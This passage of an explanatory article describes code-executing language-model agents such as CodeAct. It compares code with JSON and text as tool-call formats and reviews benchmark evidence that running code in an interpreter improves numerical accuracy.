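# Code-Executing Agents and Numerical Reasoning in Language Models

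## What is a code-executing agent?

A code-executing agent is a language model in a loop with a program that runs code. The model writes Python, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before continuing. People use such agents to analyse data, repair software and operate other programs. They are useful for numerical work because a language model can make mistakes when it calculates in text, while a computer running Python does the same sum the same way every time. The best-known version is CodeAct, a design that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Apple published in 2024.

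A code-executing agent can be compared with a bare model, which is a language model that answers in text alone, with no tool and no surrounding program that acts on its output. A bare model can still reason at length by writing out its reasoning in words before its answer, which is called chain of thought. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and software outside the model carries it out and returns the result as new text. In a code-executing agent, the tool is an interpreter, the program that executes Python code. It usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty code can do.

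The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that shapes a run: prompts, tools, the software that extracts code from the model's message, retries, memory, limits and the stopping rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, uses an equation to describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The same model can therefore be used in many different agents.

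A structured numerical task is one with a checkable numerical answer that follows from given quantities, tables or rules. Examples include calculating a growth rate from two revenue figures or a tax bill from a schedule of rates. Solving such a task requires formulation, which means turning the question into a calculation by choosing the data, formula, units and scope. It also requires execution, which means carrying out that calculation in text or in the interpreter.

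A word problem in *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between an arithmetic error and a formulation error. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. The model's chain of thought adds 93 and 39 to get 132, but then subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and gets 62 instead of 74. The arithmetic is correct but the formulation is wrong, so a Python program with the same minus sign would also return 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter takes over the arithmetic but does not guarantee that the program fits the problem. A wrong result from code that runs without an error message is a silent error.

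### Why text is a poor place to calculate

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to how likely it is to follow everything before it, which doesn't guarantee a correct digit. A model can reproduce 7 × 8 = 56 because it appears many times in the training data. To divide 655.3 by 412.7, the model must use learned patterns to approximate a procedure that a processor follows exactly, and any wrong digit becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) added in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that text is poorly suited to repetition, since a calculation with fifty steps needs fifty written steps. The chance of an error grows with each step. If each of fifty additions is right with probability 0.9, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent.

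Gao and colleagues tested how large numbers affect reasoning in text. They took GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Using chain of thought, Codex, an OpenAI model for code, solved 65.6 per cent of the original problems but under a quarter of the altered ones. They then compared the reasoning for 25 questions with and without the large number. In 16 cases the wording hardly changed, which suggests that the main failure was in the arithmetic.

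Models have improved a great deal since Codex appeared in the early 2020s, but developers still divide work between the model and code in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, Claude answers simple arithmetic directly and runs code for large numbers, many steps or results that need precision.

### The CodeAct loop

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, describe an exchange between an agent, a user and an environment, which for numerical work is the Python interpreter. A turn is one cycle of model message, execution and observation. A run goes as follows:

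1. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language. The scaffold places it after a system prompt that explains how to send code to the interpreter.
2. The model may reason in words about what to do next. CodeAct leaves this step optional.
3. The model writes a piece of Python between agreed markers, so that the scaffold can find it.
4. The scaffold extracts the code and the interpreter runs it.
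5. The interpreter returns an observation, either the printed output or an error message, and the scaffold adds it to the conversation.
6. The model reads the observation. It may correct the code, go on to the next part of the calculation, or find that it already has the result.
7. The model gives the user a final answer. If it never does, a turn limit ends the run.

The limits vary with the purpose. Wang and colleagues allowed ten turns on their own benchmark of 82 tasks, and a run ended only when the model submitted a correct answer or ran out of turns. When they collected example runs for training, their sample prompt gave the model five chances to run code or propose a solution, with at most two proposals.

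The interpreter keeps its state from one turn to the next. A variable defined in the first turn still exists in the fourth, as it would in a Jupyter notebook, the interactive Python environment that Wang and colleagues name in their example prompt. The model can load a table once, look at the first few rows, and later compute on the whole table without copying out the figures. But the model sees only the transcript, not the interpreter's state, so it sees a value only if the code prints or returns it. A variable with a wrong value keeps that value until later code overwrites it.

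Whether files and variables persist between requests depends on the scaffold, and products differ. Anthropic's tool starts each request in a fresh container unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. Files persist in a reused container in every version of the tool, but variables persist only in the newer versions, and only with an extra feature that lets code in the sandbox call other tools.

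The scaffold settles a good deal else along the way. In smolagents, an open-source agent library from the AI company Hugging Face, the developer can change almost every stage of the loop. Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference page for the library, lists the settings:

- Before the run, the developer supplies the prompt templates and may schedule separate planning steps.
- When the model's message arrives, the library looks for code between opening and closing tags, which the developer can redefine.
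- For execution, the developer chooses which extra Python packages the code may import and whether it runs on the local machine or in a separate sandbox.
- A cap on the length of printed output can cut an observation short before the model reads it.
- Between steps, the library turns its record of past outputs, actions and errors into messages for the model.
- At the end, optional checks can reject a final answer, and the run stops after 20 steps by default.

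The model's weights stay the same under all these settings, yet any of them can change the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's revenue rises from 412.7 in 2021 to 655.3 in 2025, and a user asks for the annual growth rate. The rate *g* is the constant yearly increase that leads from one figure to the other, so 412.7 × (1 + *g*)⁴ = 655.3. The exponent is four because the period contains four yearly steps, although it touches five calendar years. An agent might reason that it needs a compound growth rate and then write:

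```python
revenue_2021 = 412.7
revenue_2025 = 655.3
years = 2025 - 2021
growth = (revenue_2025 / revenue_2021) ** (1 / years) - 1
print(f"{growth:.2%}")
```

The observation is `12.25%`. The model reads it and answers that revenue grew by about 12.25 per cent a year.

Here one execution was enough. If the two figures had come from a file as text rather than numbers, the division would have raised a type error. The observation would have contained the error message, and the model could have converted the figures and run the code again. If the user next asks what revenue would be in 2026 at the same rate, the model needs only one more line, `print(revenue_2025 * (1 + growth))`, because both variables are still in memory. The result is about 735.6.

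A model without an interpreter has to find the same formula and then do the division and the fourth root in text. The ratio is 1.58784, and taking the square root twice gives 1.26009 and then 1.12254. A wrong digit in any step makes the answer wrong, and so does early rounding. Rounding the ratio to 1.59 gives 12.29 per cent, and rounding it to 1.6 gives 12.47. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, Chen and colleagues accepted chain-of-thought answers within one part in a thousand of the reference. Under that rule, 12.25 would pass here but 12.29 would not. The interpreter prevents arithmetic errors of this kind, but a program with the wrong number of years would still run without an error message.

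### From single programs to trained tool use

CodeAct combined two lines of work from the autumn of 2022. One used programs to do the calculation. In program-aided language models (PAL), the prompt contains a few worked examples that express the reasoning as Python statements and leave out the final answers. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and Python runs it once. Program of Thoughts takes the same approach and can also pass equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

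Both papers came close to a loop. Gao and colleagues noted that one could run a program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but for simplicity they ran it once at the end. Chen and colleagues returned the result to the model for one set of multiple-choice questions. In their example, a program finds that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, and the model must then add this to 11 a.m. to get the time of day. Neither design let the model see an error message and try again.

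The other line of work concerned action. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. Only actions led to observations, because thoughts changed nothing outside the model. The actions were a handful of fixed commands rather than Python. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer, and it had at most seven steps on one dataset and five on another.

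CodeAct kept this cycle and used Python for every action on the environment. Wang and colleagues contrasted this with PAL's single-run design, in which a program that fails on the first attempt counts as a failure, although even expert programmers seldom write correct code in one pass. They credited TaskWeaver, a 2023 system, with bringing code into the actions of agents. Their own contribution was to compare code with other action formats across 17 models, most of which did best with code on the harder tasks, and to build a training set of about 7,000 multi-turn examples.

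The design is now common in open-source software. According to Hugging Face's *How do multi-step agents work?*, every agent in smolagents builds on the ReAct cycle, and the library's default agent writes its actions in Python, as CodeAct does. OpenHands, a platform for software-engineering agents, named its main agent CodeActAgent.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have built code interpreters into their services. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it succeeds. Google's *Execute code with the Gemini API* describes a tool that the model can choose to use and that runs code for up to 30 seconds. Anthropic's sandbox has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access, and it returns the printed output, any error text and a number that indicates success or failure. All three fit the broad definition of a code-executing agent, but they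 are not CodeAct in the strict sense because code is one tool the model may call rather than the form every action takes.

PAL and ReAct taught the model their format through examples in the prompt, while more recent work trains the model to use the interpreter. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, can base that reward on the result of running code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. RLEF trains a model on feedback from several rounds of execution, and R1-Code-Interpreter interleaves reasoning with repeated execution in one session. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) dates the broader shift towards reinforcement learning in code-model research to 2025. This training builds the tendency to call Python into the model's weights, which makes it harder to tell how much of an agent's skill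 comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the final answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. Pass^k, a measure that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, is the chance that all k attempts at a task are correct. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are:

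$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If eight of ten attempts at a task succeed, pass@3 is 1, because any three attempts must include a success, while pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. For k = 1, both measures equal the success rate of 0.8.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run. An agent that solves the same eight of ten tasks every time and an agent that solves every task on eight of ten attempts both have a pass@1 of 0.8. Pass^3 is still 0.8 for the first agent but about 0.47 for the second.

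## Is code a better action format than JSON or text?

Code is usually the better format when a task needs many related tool calls, but the choice matters little when one call is enough. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that the strongest model in their tests solved about 20 percentage points more tasks with code than with either JSON or text. In tests from 2026, most models still did at least as well with code, but the gain was usually smaller and a few models did much worse.

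### One task in three formats

Suppose an agent has a tool, `get_revenue`, that returns one subsidiary's revenue for one year. A user asks which of twenty subsidiaries grew fastest between 2021 and 2025. In a text format, the model writes a line like `Action: get_revenue, 1, 2021`, which the scaffold splits into a tool name and its inputs. In JSON, a notation for structured data with named fields, the same request is `{"tool": "get_revenue", "subsidiary": 1, "year": 2021}`. Each request fetches one figure, so the task takes forty requests. The model must then do twenty divisions in text and pick the largest result.

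In code, the tool is a Python function, and the model can write:

```python
growth = {}
for s in range(1, 21):
    growth[s] = get_revenue(s, 2025) / get_revenue(s, 2021) - 1
best = max(growth, key=growth.get)
print(best, f"{growth[best]:.1%}")
```

The loop makes all forty calls in one action. The variable `growth` stores the results, and the model reads only the winning subsidiary's number and growth rate.

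Many current services let a model send several JSON calls in one message, which saves turns, but every figure still passes through the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of checking twenty employees' travel spending. Separate calls would load more than 2,000 expense lines into the model's context, while one script can add up the expenses and return only the two or three people who overspent.

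### The CodeAct experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared 17 models on single tool calls, where loops and variables offer no advantage, to test whether the models were simply more fluent in code. On tasks from API-Bank, an existing test of tool use, eight models did best with code and nine with JSON or text. The open models did poorly with JSON. Llama-2-7b, for example, made 11.3 per cent of calls correctly in JSON and 28.8 per cent in code. But GPT-4-1106-preview, a closed model from late 2023, scored 82.7 per cent with JSON and 76.7 per cent with code. Wang and colleagues suspected that developers had trained closed models specifically for JSON.

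The paper's own benchmark, M3ToolEval, has 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Most need several calls to several tools, and answers had to match the reference exactly. The same GPT-4 model solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code and more than seven with the other formats. The model had done better with JSON on single calls, so code's lead here probably came from combining calls rather than from the model's fluency in Python.

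Code had the highest success rate, or tied for the highest, for 12 of the 17 models. Two of those 12 were three-way ties, one of them at zero. Claude-instant-1 did better with JSON, at 31.7 per cent against 20.7 with code. Some weak open models also did worse with code. Mistral-7B solved no tasks with code and 3.7 per cent with JSON, while Lemur-70b solved 13.4 per cent with code and 15.9 with JSON. Each task is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the gap was three tasks for Mistral-7B and two for Lemur-70b. GPT-4 solved 17 more tasks with code than with text, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

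The ten-turn limit may have widened the gap, because a model that uses one turn per tool call runs out of turns sooner. Every model in the experiment had tools and ran in a loop, so the results compare action formats but don't show how much an agent improves on the model alone.

In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) later ran seven newer models on M3ToolEval and got average success rates of 46 to 74 per cent from a single code attempt. They didn't run the tasks in JSON, so it is unclear whether newer models would show a gap as large as GPT-4's.

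### Adding code to existing tools

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, tested eleven newer models with and without code execution on 323 tasks. They built simulated versions of three Tencent products: the game *Honor of Kings*, QQ Music and Tencent Meeting. In one task, the agent must tidy a player's friend list by deleting every friend who has not played with the player for 30 days, has a closeness score under 200 and has no special relationship with the player. It must also find the closest friend who meets a different set of conditions and mark that person as a favourite. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up with exactly the right changes. Hy3, one of the eleven models, made 46 tool calls on this task and failed because it left one field wrong.

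In the base version, a model could use only the products' own tools. In E-Bench-Code, it could also write Python that called them. Because models could still make ordinary calls, E-Bench-Code measures the effect of adding code, not of replacing JSON with it.

Accuracy rose for all eleven models, and the average increased from 54.6 to 63.9 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 improved from 68.78 to 81.11 per cent and moved from third place to first, overtaking Kimi K3, which gained less than four points. Gemini 3.5 Flash moved from ninth to sixth. The top four models remained the same, but their order changed.

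The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.42 to 15.86. These counts include only calls the model sends directly, and one program can make dozens more, so the agents did not necessarily look up less data. The average cost of a task with Opus 4.8 fell from $3.40 to $0.83.

For numerical work, the most relevant tasks are the 159 that Zheng and colleagues labelled as aggregation and computation, which involve counts, rankings and summaries. Average accuracy on these rose from 52.85 to 62.30 per cent, a gain of 9.45 points, which is almost the same as the gain on the whole benchmark. Tasks that involve filtering by several conditions gained 10.61 points, and those that need exact judgements about thresholds and limits gained 7.55.

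Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps computation more than reasoning, but the differences are small. The average task has nearly three labels, so part of the gain on computation tasks may come from fetching complete data rather than from better arithmetic. The tasks also suit code by design, because Opus 4.7, which generated them, could use programs to work out the solutions.

Code also made most models more reliable. For nine of the eleven models, the pass^3 scores that Zheng and colleagues report for E-Bench-Code are consistent with a total of 284 tasks rather than 323, so comparing them directly with the base version could mislead. They also scored every model in both versions on the same 265 tasks, which a twelfth model, Muse Spark 1.1, could complete without triggering its content filter. The table shows six models' results on these tasks, in per cent, without code and then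 with it.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.3 → 79.9 | 84.9 → 89.8 | 52.5 → 66.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5 → 75.8 | 85.7 → 85.7 | 56.6 → 63.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 → 75.3 | 81.1 → 85.3 | 56.6 → 64.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.3 → 60.5 | 70.9 → 77.7 | 23.4 → 41.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.6 → 45.5 | 61.9 → 70.9 | 20.8 → 21.1 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 48.6 → 50.7 | 64.5 → 70.2 | 33.2 → 27.9 |

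With code, pass^3 (the share of tasks solved on all three attempts) rose for eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Seed 2.1 Pro, which solved more tasks at least once but fewer on all three attempts. Even Opus 4.8 with code failed at least one of its three attempts on about a third of the tasks.

### Models trained to call tools in JSON

Developers now train their models to call tools in JSON, which might have removed the advantage that code had in 2024. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code and JSON on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, using 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right inputs.

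Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. But the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0 per cent against 78.6 with JSON, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points. They often wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a real line break, which crashed scripts longer than one line. Without these three models, the averages are 82.3 per cent for code and 78.0 for JSON.

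Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most from code, at 10.6 points each. They had scored only 72 to 74 per cent with JSON, while the much older GPT-4o scored 81.9. Code raised them to 83 and 84 per cent, only slightly above GPT-4o's JSON score, so part of the gain reflects how poorly they did with JSON. The tools in this test only returned their own inputs, so the scores measure whether a model wrote the right calls, but not whether it could use the results.

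Code helped some models more when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call on tasks with up to 70 calls, but on only 75 per cent of tasks with 72 calls and on none with 100. It made all 100 calls when it used code. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in JSON, so the limit is specific to some models and not inherent to JSON.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) is a pre-registered test of three open-weight models on 119 simulated office tasks, using tools that returned real results. With code instead of JSON, success rose from 85.7 to 99.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1 to 55.5 per cent for Nemotron-3-Nano. Gemma-4 gained 2.5 points, which could be chance.

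The code version also let the model search for tools instead of reading every description at the start, so the format may not explain all of its lead. When a separate small model chose the tools for both formats, code still led by 16 points for Qwen, 7 for Gemma and 11 for Nemotron. On Rai's combined measure of success, tokens and time, only Qwen's lead remained significant under a stricter statistical test.

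These results depended on how well the scaffold described the tools. Rai had written a note describing what each tool returned, such as a list or a record with certain fields. Without these notes, success with code fell to 66.4 per cent for Gemma and 16.0 for Nemotron, far below their JSON scores of 86.6 and 36.1. Qwen's score barely changed. Gemma and Nemotron probably did worse because a model writing a script must decide how to process a tool's result before seeing it, whereas a model calling the tool in JSON sees the result first.

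The format seems to matter less for agents that already have a command line. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang (2026) limited the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to a single tool for running code. Pass rates did not change significantly on computation tasks or on changes to existing software. In three of the four combinations of agent and task type, the restricted agent cost less than the cheapest alternative or was statistically tied with it.

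### Developers' own reports

Developers' reports give stronger evidence that code lowers cost than that it improves accuracy. In *Code Mode*, a post from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai (2025) argue that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only artificial examples of tool calls. The post gives no benchmark figures. GPT-4 scored better with JSON on single calls, which suggests that training can make up for the lack of real examples.

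The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives one illustrative example in which an agent uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000 by loading only the tool descriptions it needs and handling the data in code. Anthropic measured a smaller reduction, 37 per cent, in tests on complex research tasks. Accuracy rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on an internal test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5 to 51.2 per cent on another benchmark.

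Anthropic's current developer guide, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports that calling tools from code does not always improve accuracy. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, it cut billed input tokens by about 38 per cent with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which each turn needs only one or two calls, scores were also unchanged and the cost rose by about 8 per cent. Results on web research improved by an average of 11 per cent.

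The formats also overlap in practice. In Anthropic's service, the model sends its Python as a text field inside a JSON tool call, so it needs to handle both Python and JSON.

While smolagents defaults to code, OpenAI and Anthropic let developers choose between code and direct calls for each tool. OpenAI's version runs JavaScript, and its guide, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends code when a program can filter, combine or total several results. It recommends direct calls for single lookups, for actions that may need approval and for searches in which each result should influence the next step. OpenAI advises developers to start with direct calls, then compare both methods on their own tasks.

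## Why does running code improve numerical answers?

Running code helps mainly because an interpreter calculates without the slips that a model makes in text. In the experiment that most directly separates writing code from running it, writing the solution in Python without running it made almost no difference. A program also lets a model use methods that would take too many tokens to work through in words, though it is less certain how many more problems this lets the model solve.

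### Formulation and execution

A correct answer normally needs both a correct formulation and correct execution, so:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx P(\text{formulation correct}) \times P(\text{execution correct} \mid \text{formulation correct})$$

Suppose a model sets up 90 per cent of its problems correctly and, working in text, calculates correctly in 60 per cent of those. It answers about 54 per cent of all the problems correctly. With an interpreter that never miscalculates, it would answer about 90 per cent correctly, provided that it sets up problems as well in Python as in words. The interpreter cannot correct the other 10 per cent, which the model set up wrongly. These figures are approximate because a model sometimes reaches the right number from a wrong setup, by guessing or through two errors that cancel.

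Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, measured formulation and execution separately. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test formulation, they asked the model for the expression 12 × (50/60), or for *x* × (*y*/60) when letters replaced the numbers. To test execution, they gave it the expression and asked for the value. Without chain of thought, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models they tested were better at writing the expression than at evaluating it.

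Chain of thought raised accuracy on evaluation by an average of 58.7 percentage points across four models, but accuracy on formulation by only 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 with letters. Much of its benefit on word problems therefore comes from carrying out the calculation, which an interpreter can do instead. Formulation was still far from perfect. The largest Qwen model wrote the right expression with letters for 76.8 per cent of the problems, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 45.7 per cent.

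Cheng and colleagues also found signs of the two steps inside the Llama model. On simple problems, the choice between adding and subtracting appeared around layers 13 and 14, and the calculation began around layer 18. When they copied the internal state for *x* − *y* into a run on a problem that required 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2.

### How errors accumulate in text

The earlier example of fifty additions used the formula *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the chance that each step is right and *t* is the number of independent steps. Raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance that all fifty succeed from about 0.5 to 60.5 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a calculation can get before the chance of success falls to *s*:

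$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing a calculation correctly falls to one half after 69 steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends this to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer calculations possible.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by giving them a list of English words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total, so it didn't have to work out which calculation to do. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

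Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, so earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. For these models, a forecast based on first-step accuracy would overestimate accuracy on later steps.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better, and earlier mistakes did not affect them. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80 per cent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and at that rate a 50-step calculation would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Using an interpreter would therefore make such a model only slightly more accurate on short sums. But these steps were additions of one- and two-digit numbers, which are much easier than a long division or a fourth root.

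### The three-route experiment

An agent that runs code writes Python instead of reasoning in words, and a computer does the calculation instead of the model. Comparing the agent only with a model that reasons in words cannot show which difference matters. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested a method in which the model wrote a Python program and then worked through it in text to predict the output. The study compared this with reasoning in words, where the prompt forbade code, and with running the same program in a Python interpreter.

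The 40 tasks covered arithmetic, sorting, text strings, geometry, graphs and optimisation problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, for 20,034 trials of each method.

| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the row above, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% | |
| Writing code and simulating it in text | 17.37% | 0.15 (−0.30 to 0.61) |
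| Running the same code | 48.84% | 31.47 (29.20 to 33.71) |

The confidence interval puts the average benefit of simulated code over words at about 0.6 points at most, so Python notation did little, if anything, to help the models think more clearly. Simulated code and run code start from the same program, so the 31-point gap between them must come from execution.

In 33.08 per cent of trials, running the program gave the right answer but having the model simulate it did not. The reverse happened in 1.61 per cent, and the difference is the gap of 31.47 points. Since 48.84 per cent of the programs returned the right answer when run, the model got the output of a correct program wrong about two times in three (33.08/48.84).

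These figures fit the equation above. The chance of a correct formulation was about 48.8 per cent, and the chance of executing it correctly in text was about 32.3 per cent. Their product is 15.8 per cent. The other 1.6 points come from trials where the model got the right answer although its program did not produce it, perhaps because the model ignored the program and answered directly. When the interpreter ran the code, 70 per cent of the remaining failures were wrong answers rather than crashes or timeouts, which suggests errors of formulation.

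Tong and colleagues also translated programs back into words to check whether code leaves out anything useful. Models given these translations did not score significantly differently from models given reasoning originally written in words, but this evidence is weaker than the main result. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0 per cent from the question alone, 52.0 with the translation and 56.5 with its own worded reasoning. In a smaller test, the translation trailed by as much as 13 points when the translator had no examples to follow.

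The size of the main gap depends on the tasks. On three simple arithmetic tasks, accuracy was 46.2 per cent in words, 47.3 per cent with simulated code and 86.2 per cent with run code. On ten other tasks, including some that involved sorting, every method scored zero. Python can sort a list in one line, so the zeros are more likely due to a fault in the answer format or grading than to difficulty. Including these tasks lowers all three averages and makes the gaps between them look slightly smaller.

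The advantage of running code also depends on the models. All six were small, cheap or old by 2026 standards, and each had to return its reasoning and answer in a fixed JSON structure, which may have discouraged lengthy reasoning. Tong and colleagues also tried two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 per cent when it reasoned in words, 41.4 per cent when it simulated running code and 54.0 per cent when the code was actually run, a much smaller advantage than the six models showed.

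We can't tell from Claude Opus 4.6's scores whether notation matters for stronger models, because many of its answers with code are missing. Opus scored 52.7 per cent on 330 answers in words, 73.4 per cent on 158 with simulated code and 77.5 per cent on 138 with run code. If every missing answer counted as wrong, it would score 49.7 per cent in words and 30.6 per cent with run code, while GPT-5.4 would still do best with run code, at 50.0 per cent.

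Some reasoning models are good at simulating short programs. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four of them to predict the behaviour of 427 programs that averaged about ten lines. The models were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of input. Their most common mistakes were computation errors, such as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8. Giving the models results from a tool corrected 58 per cent of these errors. Execution was still the weak point, but it lowered these models' accuracy far less than it did for the six models in the three-route experiment.

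### Longer numbers and more operations

If an interpreter removes execution errors but leaves formulation errors, it should help more with long numbers than with long chains of operations. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) introduces GSM-AB, a benchmark that varies number length and operation count separately. Its 2,000 arithmetic word problems use numbers of three to six digits and need two to six operations. Problems with longer numbers have the same arithmetic structure as those with shorter ones, but different stories.

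In one experiment, three copies of Qwen3-8B were trained on the same 1,353 questions. One copy learned to answer in words, one in Python and one in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians also use to check proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems with six-digit numbers.

| Operations | Words | Python | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 | 49 | 100 | 98 |
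| 4 | 46 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 17 | 93 | 96 |
| 6 | 11 | 87 | 86 |
| All | 38.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |

Python and Lean scored almost the same despite their very different notation. Sixteen of the problems were solved only by the Python copy and 14 only by the Lean copy, a difference well within chance. This fits the view that execution matters more than notation, although Liu and Ran did not test simulated code. All 500 Python programs ran, so the fall from 100 to 87 per cent came entirely from silent errors.

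In the main experiment, which compared words with Lean on all 2,000 problems, extra digits and extra operations had different effects, as expected. Each extra digit lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 7 points in words but did not lower it in Lean. Each extra operation, between two and four, reduced the score by about 11 points in words and 3 in Lean. The interpreter handles the arithmetic on longer numbers, but the model still has to express every additional relation correctly.

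A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had far more trouble with those relations. As the number of operations rose from two to six, the share of its Lean programs that ran fell only from 98.3 to 91.5 per cent, but the share that gave the right answer fell from 86.5 to 19.5 per cent.

The experiments probably exaggerate how badly current models do arithmetic in words. Liu and Ran turned off the models' extended reasoning, and in the main experiment they limited answers in words to 256 tokens, compared with 384 for Lean. That leaves little room to multiply six-digit numbers step by step. The gap between words and Lean also varied among larger models that had no special training. On the hardest 100 problems, with six digits and six operations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76 in words and 94 in Lean, while Qwen3.5-27B solved 21 in words and 92 in Lean.

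### Taking the interpreter away

Running code also gives a model more turns, a working program to refer back to and a chance to reconsider. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested whether these factors could explain the benefit by letting models run code for one step of a task and then disabling execution for the next.

The task is a logic puzzle with a hidden rule that has many terms. Each term is 0 or 1 on a given row of data, and the rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows, and must identify the next term. To do this, it has to evaluate the known terms on each row and cancel their effect. With 127 known terms, about half of which are active on a typical row, that can take roughly 2,000 small evaluations. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

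Even very strong models could not solve these puzzles reliably in text. With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten puzzles out of ten and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved three out of 100. When they could run code, they solved 50 and 49 out of 50. With 255 known terms, Sol solved one puzzle in 100 without code and Opus solved none. With code, Opus solved 49 out of 50 and Sol solved 44. Server errors caused four of Sol's six failures.

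Koplow and colleagues used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, for the test with execution disabled. With 31 terms already known, each model first found a term by running code. The researchers kept the whole conversation, including the successful program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code and gave it new rows for the next term. The smaller model was right 0.2 per cent of the time and the larger one 0.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. Three chances to revise the answer did not help either model.

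A working program and time to reflect therefore did not help here without execution. This agrees with the three-route experiment, but the puzzle was so hard for these models in text that a small benefit from notation or reflection could not have shown up. Such a benefit might show up on an easier task.

Feedback from execution did help the smaller, weaker model. With 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its code. A single-run design like PAL would not have provided that part of the benefit.

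### Can code bring new problems within reach?

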